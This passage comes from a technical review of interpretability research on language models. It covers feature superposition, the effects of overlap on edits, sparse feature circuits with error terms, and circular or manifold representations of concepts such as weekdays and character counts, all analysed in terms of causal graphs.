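where each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ can be true or false. Distributed alignment search found a subspace that seemed to hold the answer o₅ but scored only about 78 percent. In the group where swaps worked, "o₁ AND o₂" was almost always false, so the answer depended only on o₃. The subspace had tracked o₃ and matched the answer whenever the rest of the formula made no difference. Li and colleagues added "o₁ AND o₂" to the causal model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which then revealed o₁ as a component of it.

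The low score thus indicated that the causal model was missing a variable. Such a variable need not be a hidden common cause. In this example, the missing variable "o₁ AND o₂" is independent of o₃, but it affects whether swapping o₃ changes the answer. Adding a bidirected edge would be the wrong fix because the model needed an interaction, and the edge would add a correlation instead.

Li and colleagues studied a task in which Gemma-2-2B has to retrieve a person or object from one of ten short descriptions. In the causal model, Gemma looks up the position of the relevant description. Swaps worked well for the first three positions and the last, but poorly for those in between. Li and colleagues found this pattern from the graph, while earlier researchers had found it by checking each position.

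The method is less convincing for the language of a city. Using a version of distributed alignment search trained to separate several attributes, Li and colleagues scored only 14.3 percent in Llama-3.1 8B. MIB's score of 70 is not directly comparable because it used a different set of attributes and a different version of the search. Li and colleagues also found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking cities, with scores of about 98 percent inside each. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no information about language would also score well. Swaps between the groups are a more useful test, and those mostly failed.

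Choosing inputs after seeing which swaps succeed also makes it easier to get a high score. Li and colleagues address this by training a classifier to assign new inputs to the groups, and it was right about 90 percent of the time on the language task. This accuracy shows that the groups are not an accident of the sample, but it does not make the causal model more informative within a group where the variable never changes.

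## Editing features and reducing their overlap

The edits described so far took a network's feature directions as given. If overlap between directions causes side effects, one remedy is to retrain the dictionary and the network together until the directions overlap less. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) tried this on a language model in *Superposition Without Interference* and proved a theorem relating overlap to an edit's error.

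### A common cause of the correct output and the activations

Their causal graph has four variables. A latent state f, the list of feature values, influences both the correct output and the model's activations h = Wf. The activations then determine the model's output:

f → correct output
f → h → model's output

The latent state is a common cause of the correct output and the activations h, so a diagram that omits the latent state needs a bidirected edge between them. Activations can therefore predict the correct output without influencing it, and editing h changes only the model's output.

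Miller and colleagues judge an edit by imagining a rise of δ in feature j of the latent state. This changes the correct output and shifts the activations by δwⱼ, as if a researcher had added that vector. The error is the difference between the new correct output and the output computed from the shifted activations. The features may be correlated, but raising one leaves the others unchanged. The set-up therefore excludes features that influence one another, and all the entanglement in the theorem comes from overlapping directions.

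The principle of independent causal mechanisms holds that the rules by which variables arise from their causes neither influence nor carry information about one another. For example, replacing the rule by which a thermostat switches on a boiler does not change how the boiler heats water. Miller and colleagues conclude from this principle that editing one feature should not alter the effects of others, and they propose using nearly perpendicular feature directions to achieve this.

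The principle does not strictly require perpendicular directions. In the two-neuron layer, adding w₁ changes readout 2 because feature 1 is one of its causes, but the rule r₂ = f₂ − f₁/2 − f₃/2 stays the same. Overlap spreads the effects of an edit without making the mechanisms depend on one another, so any argument for reducing it has to be based on the size of the side effects.

### The bound on a single-feature edit

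The theorem assumes that the model reads each feature by projecting h onto that feature's own direction, which gives the readouts WᵀWf. A matrix A then converts feature values into scores for the possible outputs, and a softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The correct output uses the true values f with the same A. After the edit, the two sets of scores differ by

A(WᵀW − I)(f + δeⱼ)

where eⱼ is a list with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. If the directions were perpendicular, WᵀW would equal the identity matrix I and the difference would be zero. Otherwise, the expected squared distance between the two probability vectors is at most

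½‖A‖²(B + δ²Sⱼ)

Here ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can lengthen a vector. B is the expected squared interference before the edit, summed over all readouts. Sⱼ is the sum of the squared overlaps between wⱼ and every other direction, so δ²Sⱼ is the part due to the edit.

For three directions 120 degrees apart, each overlap is −1/2, and

Sⱼ = 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2

Suppose that each of three features raises the score of a different word by the feature's value, so that A is the identity matrix. No feature is on before the edit, which raises feature 1 by 1. The bound on the squared distance is 1/4. The correct scores are (1, 0, 0), which give probabilities of about (0.58, 0.21, 0.21). The model's scores are (1, −1/2, −1/2), which give about (0.69, 0.15, 0.15). The squared distance between these probabilities is 0.02, less than a tenth of the bound. A ReLU on the readouts would remove the error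 in this case, but the theorem does not cover models that use one.

### The floor for a large dictionary

Dividing the minimum total of squared overlaps, d(d − m)/m, by the number of features gives the lowest possible average of Sⱼ:

(d − m)/m

For three directions in a plane, this floor is exactly 1/2, so the 120-degree arrangement is already the best possible. Miller and colleagues used a dictionary of 65,536 features for a layer with 2,304 dimensions, which gives a floor of about 27.4. No training method can get the average below this floor without reducing the number of features.

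The individual overlaps can still be very small. If they were all equal at the floor, each would be about 0.02, or an angle of nearly 89 degrees. Randomly chosen directions come close to the floor, with an average Sⱼ of about 28.4. A penalty on overlap can therefore do little more than remove the overlap a learned dictionary has beyond that of a random one.

At this scale the bound is almost uninformative. The squared distance between two probability vectors cannot exceed 2, but with ‖A‖ = 1 and δ = 1 the edit contributes 13.7 to the bound, so the bound excludes no possible error. The edit's contribution falls below 2 only if ‖A‖δ is less than about 0.38, yet ‖A‖ is at least 1 whenever some feature of strength 1 can change some output's score by 1.

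The bound is so loose partly because it includes interference with every readout, whether or not the feature is active. In the experiment, only 20 of the 65,536 dictionary entries could be active at once. At the floor, an edit of size 1 disturbs each readout by about 0.02. The squared disturbances add up to about 0.008 for 20 typical active features, compared with 27.4 for the whole dictionary. If later layers suppress small readouts of inactive features, nearly all of the interference counted in the theorem is harmless, but the small disturbances can accumulate if those layers respond linearly.

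Miller and colleagues also derive a version for sparse features. When K randomly chosen features are active, with independent values of mean zero and variance σ², the average bound becomes

½‖A‖²S(Kσ² + δ²)

where S is the average of Sⱼ. Sparsity lowers the interference present before the edit, but it does not lower the edit's own term. With K = 20 and σ = δ, the interference that was already there accounts for 20/21 of the bound.

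An average also hides the pairs that matter most for editing. Two features with an overlap of 0.9 add only 0.81 to each other's sum of squared overlaps, which is small compared with 27, but a researcher could hardly edit one without changing the other's readout.

Conversely, features can overlap heavily without interfering, as the "cat" and "happy" probes showed. Garg and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which every feature direction contains the same large component, so all the directions are nearly parallel. The probes share a different component, nearly perpendicular to the first. With overlaps of 0.9, the sum for a dictionary of 65,536 features would be about 53,000, yet the probes recover sparse features accurately if the layer is wide enough. Garg and colleagues prove that this arrangement is impossible if directions and probes must all have lengths close to 1. In that case,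 accurate recovery requires the directions to be nearly perpendicular.

The theorem is most useful as a reason to expect that reducing overlap will reduce error. Miller and colleagues ran a small simulation with 12 features in 8 dimensions, and the dictionary with the least overlap had the lowest error, although the bounds were not tight there either.

### Retraining Gemma with less overlap

For the main experiment, Miller and colleagues placed a Top-K autoencoder after layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. They first trained the autoencoder further on mathematical word problems, adding to its loss a penalty proportional to the sum of squared overlaps. To save computation, they penalised only 1,024 randomly drawn features at each training step. They then froze the dictionary directions and retrained the language model's attention layers and the autoencoder's encoder. The later layers received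 only the autoencoder's reconstruction of layer 13's output.

They tested penalty strengths of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The overlap fell steadily as the penalty rose, and accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not change significantly.

To test edits, they found 12 dictionary features for male first names and chose 30 problems about a man or boy. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem was active, they set it to zero and switched on the feature for another name. Replacing each of the 12 names with each of the other 11 in all 30 problems gave 3,960 tests. Ideally, the model would use the new name and otherwise reason as before. In one informal test, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman while still reaching the correct answer of 624 pages.

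The new name appeared in 62.2 percent of answers without the penalty and in 74.9 percent with the strictest penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases. If the tests were independent, the 95 percent margin of error on each percentage would be about 1.5 points, so sampling error would be an unlikely explanation for the 12.7-point gap. But the tests reuse the same 30 problems and 12 names. Also, only one model was trained at each penalty strength, so the margins of error do not include variation between training runs.

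Two other measures compare the answers before and after the swap. The first is the proportion of the original answer's tokens that reappear in the same order. The second is the difference in how often the answers use each dictionary feature. Brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Penalty | Original tokens preserved | Difference in features used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 (0.756–0.771) | 0.222 (0.219–0.225) |
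| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 (0.739–0.750) | 0.254 (0.252–0.257) |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 (0.723–0.735) | 0.235 (0.232–0.239) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 (0.766–0.779) | 0.214 (0.211–0.217) |

The strictest penalty gave the best result on both measures, though its interval for preserved tokens overlaps with the interval without a penalty. The two weaker penalties made both measures worse, even though they reduced the overlap between features. If this overlap were the main source of side effects, both measures should have improved steadily as it fell.

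Results were similarly mixed for swaps of animals and places. Under the strictest penalty, the preserved proportion rose from 0.76 to 0.82 for animals, but the intervals for the difference in features overlapped. For places, the difference in features fell from 0.24 to 0.18 and the preserved proportion hardly changed. In Llama 3.2 1B, a second model with a smaller dictionary, stricter penalties again led to more answers with the new name.

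The rise from 62 to 75 percent means that the edits had their intended effect more often, but the theorem concerns unintended effects. In their steering experiments, Mueller and colleagues used probes to measure every labelled concept after each edit, and they often found large side effects from autoencoder edits. A similar test would show more directly whether the penalty makes edits more selective. First names are also an easy case because the name does not affect the numerical answer. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest trying other tasks.

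During retraining, both the dictionary and the layers that use it could adapt to less overlap. The experiment's success therefore shows that a model can work with features that overlap less, not that the original Gemma's features were separable. The model with no penalty went through the same retraining, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty. But it includes only retrained models, so it doesn't show how well the same swaps would work in the original.

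Miller and colleagues argue that retraining did not change what the features mean, because each feature they report kept the same index at every penalty strength. Automatic descriptions of the features were also about equally accurate in all four models. But the model with the strictest penalty used only about two thirds as many features as the one with no penalty. If all 65,536 features had been in use before, losing a third of them would lower the floor from 27 to about 18, so part of the apparent gain in separability may come from representing fewer things.

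### What the dictionary leaves out

In Miller and colleagues' retrained model, whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct was lost. Researchers studying an unmodified model usually have to keep that remainder, because the model depends on it. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activations as

h = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + b + ε

The zᵢ are the values of the dictionary entries, the vᵢ are their directions, and b is a constant vector. The error term ε is the difference between h and the autoencoder's reconstruction, so the equation is always exact. Replacing h with the right-hand side leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, and a researcher can then edit each part separately.

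A sparse feature circuit is a causal graph whose nodes are dictionary entries and error terms from different parts of the network. To build one, Marks and colleagues start with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a measure of the output such as the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in this measure after patching the node's value from the second prompt into a run on the first. Running a separate experiment for every node would take too long, so they estimate the effects from gradients:

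effect ≈ (gradient of the measure with respect to the node) × (change in the node)

This needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the nodes together. The main results use a more accurate version that averages gradients at ten points between the two values. The graph keeps the nodes and arrows whose estimated effects exceed a threshold.

Marks and colleagues tested the feature circuits by setting everything outside them to its average value. For choosing between singular and plural verbs, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 accounted for most of Gemma-2-2B's. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B to account for half. Comparing node counts is biased towards the feature circuits, because they include error nodes, each of which can contain hundreds of dimensions. When the researchers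 removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped severely and did not recover however many features the circuit contained. Removing the error nodes of attention and MLP layers did less damage.

The circuits also allowed useful edits. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They inspected the 67 features in the Pythia classifier's circuit, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 62 to 88 percent, and its agreement with gender fell from 87 to 54 percent, close to chance. Refitting the final classifier on the original biased data raised accuracy to 93 percent without restoring the bias. Deleting randomly chosen features had almost no effect.

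Editing the network separated gender from profession, which no amount of data from the biased set could have done. The autoencoder had learned its features from other text, where gender and profession do not always go together, and a person judged which features were relevant. The edit changed 55 features at once, so it does not show that any single feature isolates gender.

### Error terms as hidden common causes

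Suppose the dictionary for one layer has no entry for "the subject is plural". That information ends up in the error term, ε. If two features in the next layer respond to it, one promoting "are" and another promoting "they", ε influences both. A graph with only dictionary entries would need a bidirected edge between the two features. A graph with an error node can instead have an ordinary arrow from that node to each feature.

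An error term is therefore a hidden common cause only when the graph leaves it out. Marks and colleagues include it, record it for every prompt and estimate its effects, but they lack an interpretation of it because the node combines everything missing from the dictionary. The "are" feature might respond to one part of ε and the "they" feature to a separate part. Both would then have an arrow from the same node without sharing a cause, so two arrows from an error node do not establish a specific shared cause.

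Error terms also differ from the hidden variables in a strictly semi-Markovian model, which have no causes of their own. An error term is a function of the activations, so it depends on everything earlier in the network. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels and Smith, 2024) found that a linear function of the activations can predict about half of the error vector and over 90 percent of its length.

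If an autoencoder reconstructs a feature at, for example, 90 percent of its true strength, the other 10 percent goes into the error term ε, which then rises and falls with that feature. Deleting the dictionary entry leaves a tenth of the feature in place. In this case, it would be wrong to treat ε as independent noise or to assume that the dictionary entry contains all of the feature's effect.

When a graph omits the error term ε, Tian and Pearl's conversion can produce an ordinary arrow as well as a bidirected edge, because an earlier feature may influence a later one through ε. Adding only bidirected edges would leave out that arrow, and the graph would then imply that editing the earlier feature has no effect through the missing part of the dictionary.

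A larger dictionary may not solve the problem, since Engels and Smith found that larger autoencoders mostly struggle with the same passages as smaller ones. They suggest that the part of the error that cannot be predicted linearly may be fundamentally different from the rest. To test whether the error ε contains a particular common cause of two later features, a researcher could move part of ε from one prompt to another, keep the dictionary entries fixed, and see whether both features change. Deleting residual-stream errors lowers performance, which shows that something in them matters but not which part. Deleting errors from many layers at once may also produce activations unlike those that normally occur in the model.

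### Predicting failures from angles

If overlap causes interference, a model should make more mistakes on inputs that combine concepts with similar representations. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Adversarial Concept Search* without editing anything. They recorded activations for each concept separately and subtracted the average for prompts of the same general kind, because differences between kinds of prompt otherwise dominated the angles between concept vectors. They then scored each combination by how closely its concepts' vectors aligned, which for pairs of concepts amounts to ranking them by the absolute cosine between the two vectors.

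Perfect readouts are possible even when two directions overlap, so the prediction depends on noise. If two unit-length directions have overlap c, a probe that reads one and ignores the other must have length at least

1/√(1 − c²)

The error from random noise grows in proportion to this length. Compared with the error for perpendicular features, it is 1.15 times as large when c = 0.5 and 2.29 times as large when c = 0.9. Lu and colleagues make the same general argument using theorems about recovering sparse signals from noisy measurements.

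They first trained 24 small transformers on SCAN, an artificial language of commands such as "jump twice", varying the width of the network and the share of commands in the training data. Combinations with more similar representations were usually harder. Across individual examples, though, the correlation between similarity and correctness ranged only from −0.28 to 0.05, so similarity accounted for at most about 8 percent of the variance in correctness. The three positive correlations came from models already more than 99 percent accurate.

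The test on Llama-3.2-3B used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and included only those where the model could answer each step separately. When the questions were grouped by similarity, the correlation between similarity and accuracy was −0.855. Averaging within groups removes most of the variation between questions, so this correlation is a poor measure of how reliably the method predicts a single mistake. The ranking beat a baseline based on the overall error rate, and it also did so for every language in a test of recalling facts in languages other than English.

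These results show that geometry is associated with errors, but not that overlap causes them. A concept's frequency in the training text might be a hidden common cause of overlap and error, affecting both how distinct the concept's representation is and how well the model combines it with others. Lu and colleagues compare facts within each language, which removes differences between languages but not between common and rare facts. The vectors are also activations for whole concepts, so they may be similar because the concepts share features rather than because separate features overlap.

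Changing the overlap and measuring the errors would be a stronger test. Miller and colleagues reduced overlap, and accuracy on ordinary mathematics problems did not change significantly. Their problems were not chosen to combine overlapping concepts, so the result does not settle whether overlap causes errors. Lu and colleagues note that some overlap is helpful, as when "December" helps a compressed network reconstruct "Christmas". A causal model of errors would need to distinguish helpful overlap from harmful overlap.

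### Small disturbances and feature directions

A network that computes with superposed features has to stop interference from building up over many layers. It could do this by ignoring small disturbances while still responding to real features. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) looks for signs of this in six language models.

Earlier experiments had found that changing a model's activations often has very little effect on later layers until the change passes some threshold. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing their length, and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. They recorded how far they had to rotate the activations before the effect passed a threshold, first for two candidate feature directions separately and then for mixtures of the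 two.

They describe the response to a disturbance v with the formula

response = F(c₁|u₁·v|ᵖ + c₂|u₂·v|ᵖ + …)

where the uᵢ are candidate feature directions, the cᵢ are the model's sensitivities to them, and F is an unspecified function. With p = 2, mixtures pass the threshold at the same size as pure directions, once differences in sensitivity are taken into account. With p > 2, a mixture must be larger. For an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions, it must be larger by a factor of

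2^(1/2 − 1/p)

Superposition makes p = 2 inadequate because a response based on squares can single out at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions. In the two-neuron layer, the squared readouts of a unit-length disturbance add up to 3/2 whichever way it points. If the sensitivities are equal, the three feature directions have no special status. (A power of 4 also gives the same total in every direction there, so p > 2 is necessary but not always sufficient.)

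The averages for Gemma-2-9B were as follows.

| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Chosen for large downstream effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Difference between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal component | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

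The matched prompts differed in one concept, as in "He ran home" and "She ran home". The directions from these prompts also gave values above 2 in the other five models and under many changes to the method. The comparison with random prompts is especially useful because those prompts are averaged in the same way but don't share a concept. The result for directions chosen for their large effect is less surprising, since moving away from a direction of high sensitivity should reduce the response.

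The difference is consistent but small. With p between 2.3 and 2.4, an even mixture has to be only about 5 or 6 percent larger than a pure direction to have the same effect. Imperfect estimates of the feature directions may hide a larger difference. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 along the true directions and fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 along directions whose cosine similarity to the true ones was about 0.8.

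Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim caution that the insensitivity to small changes might be a general robustness unrelated to correcting interference. The model might also be returning unusual activations to a curved region where normal activations lie, without treating fixed directions as features. In preliminary attempts to find features by searching for high p, they found directions that did not otherwise behave like features. They also excluded pairs with a cosine of 0.1 or more, because their method has to make the two directions perpendicular first. This removed 210 of the 528 pairs of matched-prompt directions, including many pairs of languages, so the experiment leaves out the features most likely to be entangled through overlap.

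If models do suppress small disturbances, an edit's side effects depend on its size as well as its direction. Under the linear mixing graph, doubling an edit doubles its effect on every other readout, and later layers would respond in proportion. With a threshold, a small edit could leave other features' effects unchanged while a larger edit in the same direction disturbs them. Steering at five times a feature's normal maximum may therefore reveal entanglement that rarely matters in ordinary use, and a causal graph fitted to such edits could contain arrows for effects that don't occur at normal strengths.

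## Evidence from geometry and weights for other accounts of features

The equation h = Wf gives each feature one number and one direction. If a layer doesn't work that way, some of the overlap between features may come from the researcher's choice of variables. Suppose a layer spaces the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. If each day counts as a feature, the layer has seven directions in two dimensions, and neighbouring days overlap by cos(360°/7), or about 0.62. If the directions are unit vectors, adding the Monday direction while Tuesday is active gives a vector of length 1.8 that points halfway between the two.

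If "day" is instead one variable with seven values, the edit replaces Tuesday with Monday, and no Tuesday feature remains to interfere. The seven on/off features also fail Woodward's test of independent fixability, since a token that names a day names only one. A graph of these features could need edges between all 21 pairs to reproduce this constraint, and the day itself would be the hidden common cause behind every edge.

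### Circles for days and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed that some features are vectors that cannot usefully be split into single numbers. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates divides it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. They searched GPT-2 for such features by grouping sparse autoencoder entries with similar directions, rebuilding the activations from one group at a time, and scoring how hard the result was to split. Among 1,000 groups, those for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and each formed a circle in calendar order.

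They then tested whether models use such circles by giving them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly. For each question, the researchers moved the day or month to a new position on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Position on the circle is therefore enough for these models to identify the day or month in the question. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

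In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months by ordinary addition instead of rotating a circular representation. When asked for the month six months after August, it first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. Using distributed alignment search, they located the month and the number of months to add just before the MLP in layer 18, where over 95 percent of swaps gave the predicted answer. Just after that MLP, swapping the inputs worked much less well, and swapping the result began to work.

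To find out what the result represented, they moved it into ordinary addition prompts. The model then gave the predicted sum in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high (such as 114 for 14) as matches. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums stand for March. A variable that recorded only a position on a twelve-month circle would have had the same value for both.

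The sum lies on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and the same 28 neurons compute it for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Steering with these circles required amplifying them tenfold, so they may not carry the whole sum. These results are still consistent with the account of multi-dimensional features, but the model does not use the most visible circle for the arithmetic. The causal graph has arrows from the month and the number to the sum, and from the sum to the answer. These relations can be explained without a hidden common cause.

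### Seven states or a continuous ring

If the variable is a position on a circle, the points between two days should represent times between them. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this, as "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) repeated the test with exact clock times in Llama-3.1-8B. The time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it by similar amounts.

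They also edited the activations in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Edits of the same size along a direction for early and late times, which lay outside the plane of the circle, changed it by one to two hours.

Prompts that expressed uncertainty between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", did not fill the gaps either. Their activations stayed close to the line from the centre to one of the two days and moved inwards as the odds became more even. At even odds they were 21 to 27 percent closer to the centre than when the prompt expressed no uncertainty. A variable with seven values and a strength fits these results better than an angle does.

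The effect of steering depended on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's behaviour changed little near each day and quickly in between. At layer 28, close to the output, it changed more smoothly. Smooth steering had been one of the main arguments for a continuous ring, but an edit so close to the output acts almost directly on the scores for the words. The evidence from sensitivity has its own weakness, because the scores for weekday names account for much of the pattern. Days are also an unfavourable case for continuity because there are only seven of them.

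### Counting along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. This requires tracking the number of characters so far on the current line, although the model's input consists of tokens of different lengths. The researchers averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages, which lay along a twisting curve. Researchers often call such a curve or surface a manifold.

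The model represents the count along a curve, even though a linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985, which might suggest a single direction. A straight line would need to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, while 150 perpendicular directions would take up 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise between the two, and attention heads can rotate it to compare the current count with the line width.

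Gurnee and colleagues deleted the subspace containing the curve and found that this mainly harmed the prediction of new lines. In a second test, they took a prompt at character 42 and replaced its activation with the average for other character counts. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Positions along this curve correspond to values that occur in text and affect the output, unlike the space between two weekdays.

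Ten dictionary entries also describe the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Neighbouring entries are active together and distant ones exclude each other, so a graph of the entries alone would contain many apparent relations. Because every entry depends on the count, a graph that includes the count can replace these relations with an arrow from the count to each entry. Probes for one count also respond faintly to some distant counts because the curve has so few dimensions. This interference is between values of the same variable, so it gives no reason to add a second cause.

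Autoencoders often divide curves less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared five types on Llama-3.1-8B. In principle, a few entries could span the subspace that contains a curve, or many entries could each cover a short stretch of the curve. The trained autoencoders mixed these solutions and needed many more entries than the curves had dimensions, so steering with one entry may push the activation off the curve. The entries' directions did not reveal which ones belonged together, and patterns of joint activity worked better. This casts some doubt on grouping entries by direction, as Engels and colleagues did.

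Superposition can still occur between such features. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from each active manifold, and the subspaces must overlap if their dimensions add up to more than the layer has. The earlier lower limit on overlap carries over with only one change. If the subspaces have K dimensions in total, the squared overlaps between perpendicular axes of different subspaces add up to at least

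K(K − m)/m

For 1,000 circles in a layer of 768 dimensions, K is 2,000 and the total is at least about 3,200. Treating "day" as one variable removes the interference among days, but editing the day can still disturb the month. A hidden common cause may also make days and months covary in the text, whatever the geometry.

The main practical objection to curved features is that researchers mostly find them when they already know which variable to look for. Gurnee and colleagues could label every activation with a count, but nobody has such a scale for most concepts. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and could not say whether such features were rare or their method had missed them.

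### Shared properties

A network can also store many things in few dimensions by describing each one with a few shared properties. Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* (2023) calls this composition and distinguishes it from superposition. The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a network that represents coloured shapes. With three colours and three shapes, six directions can describe all nine combinations, but a large autoencoder may learn one entry for each combination.

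Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length one. The activation for a red circle is the sum of the red and circle directions. If all activations are rescaled to length one, the red circle's overlap with a red square is 1/2, because they share a colour, and its overlap with a blue square is zero. Nine entries would therefore look like features in superposition, although the six properties do not interfere. A sparsity penalty may favour the nine entries over the six directions, for the same reason that it merged the dog and poodle directions.

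The clock-time experiment provides good evidence of composition. Gupta and colleagues paired each of 22 hours with each of seven days, giving 154 combinations. One direction mostly encoded the hour, and a plane at an angle of 88 degrees to it mostly encoded the day, so describing these activations does not require 154 features. This arrangement might not hold for properties that, unlike the hours and days here, rarely vary separately.

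Composition and superposition can occur together, though Anthropic describes a trade-off between them. One reason for the trade-off is that superposition works best when few features are active, while a code of shared properties activates several for every object. With six perpendicular properties, overlap disappears once the graph has variables for colour and shape, but it returns when there are more properties than dimensions. If ripeness influences both the colour and the shape of a fruit, a graph that omits ripeness still needs a bidirected edge between colour and shape, even when their directions are perpendicular.

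Neurons can also mix features when there is room for all of them, as in the earlier example of directions rotated by 45 degrees. Such mixing can even be useful. Consider two features and two neurons that respond linearly, and suppose that no single weight can exceed 1 in size. With one neuron per feature, a feature of value 1 reaches the output at strength 1. Now let both the input and output weights be

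H = [1 1; 1 −1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each neuron mixes both features, but H·H is twice the identity matrix, so each feature reaches its own output at strength 2 and has no effect on the other. A classifier whose loss keeps falling as the correct answer's lead grows can benefit from this extra strength. Because the two features play the same role in the mixture, it makes sense to call it symmetric.

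Ordinary weight decay does not favour this arrangement, because two separate neurons with weights of √2 achieve the same strength with the same sum of squares. The mixing helps only if something limits each weight individually. In either case, rotating the coordinates back gives each feature its own variable, and no bidirected edge is needed if the features are independent.

### Features that interact

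Adding up features also assumes that the vector for one does not depend on the others. Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, argues that activations encode how features combine as well as which ones are present. "Surprise" means something different with "birthday" than with "diagnosis". For two features, the simplest version of this idea is

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₁f₂u

where the vector u appears only when both are active.

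Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder with 50,000 entries on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. A second model then used the active entries to predict what the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. This model had a linear part, which added a fixed vector for each entry, and a nonlinear part, which responded to products of entries. Together, the two parts reduced the reconstruction error by 23 percent. Training the autoencoder and the second model jointly reduced it by 41 percent, from 0.275 to 0.162.

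Most of this improvement does not support the hypothesis. In the first experiment, the linear part made 95.5 percent of the correction, and adding a fixed vector for each entry is equivalent to changing that entry's dictionary direction. The comparison also limited the autoencoder to its 250 strongest entries, which gave it an error of 0.37, while Claflin reports 0.136 for the trained autoencoder itself. In the joint model, the linear part alone reduced the distortion of the language model's predictions by 50.9 percent, and adding the nonlinear part increased that reduction to only 51.9 percent.

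In the more relevant experiment, Claflin varied the formality and emotion of texts and edited one feature from the nonlinear part. The feature's effect on formal and informal words depended on whether the words were emotional, with a p-value of 0.027. This is weak evidence from one feature among 7,500. Later layers could also have produced the interaction, so it may not have been present in the edited activations. In Mueller and colleagues' steering experiments, combined effects were almost exact sums of the individual effects, which suggests that strong interactions are not typical, at least for broad properties such as tense and sentiment.

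A simpler test would compare the average activations for the four combinations of two features:

h(both) − h(first only) − h(second only) + h(neither) = u

Even a large u would not settle the interpretation, because u could be the direction of an ordinary third feature, "both are present". On both accounts, the graph needs a node for the combination, with arrows from features 1 and 2.

Omitting this node can make the two features look entangled. If feature 2 is present, changing a text to switch on feature 1 adds w₁ + u, while a researcher who edits the activations may add only w₁. Adding a bidirected edge between the two features would be the wrong correction, as with the logical formula that Li and colleagues studied. The missing node is a hidden common cause only when two later features both respond to u.

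### Dividing the weights into mechanisms

The variables a network uses may not add up to its activations. Suppose one neuron responds to anything red and another responds only to red circles. The network then uses the variables "red", "circle" and "red circle". Its activation for a red circle is r + c, the sum of the red and circle directions. Adding a separate term for "red circle", also with direction r + c, gives 2(r + c), twice the actual activation. Halving every value corrects the sum, but then the values no longer match what the two neurons respond to.

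Choosing one set of terms makes part of the network hard to describe. Suppose there are 30 colours and 30 shapes. Explaining the red-circle neuron takes two arrows with a dictionary of the 60 properties and only one with a dictionary of the 900 combinations, but explaining the neuron for red with the larger dictionary takes 30.

"Red circle" is arguably only a function of "red" and "circle", and so doesn't need its own dictionary entry. A causal graph can still include it as a node with arrows from "red" and "circle", because the variables in a causal graph don't have to sum to the activations. But no edit to the activations can switch that node off while leaving "red" and "circle" on. A researcher would have to change the neuron that detects the combination, or the weights leading into it.

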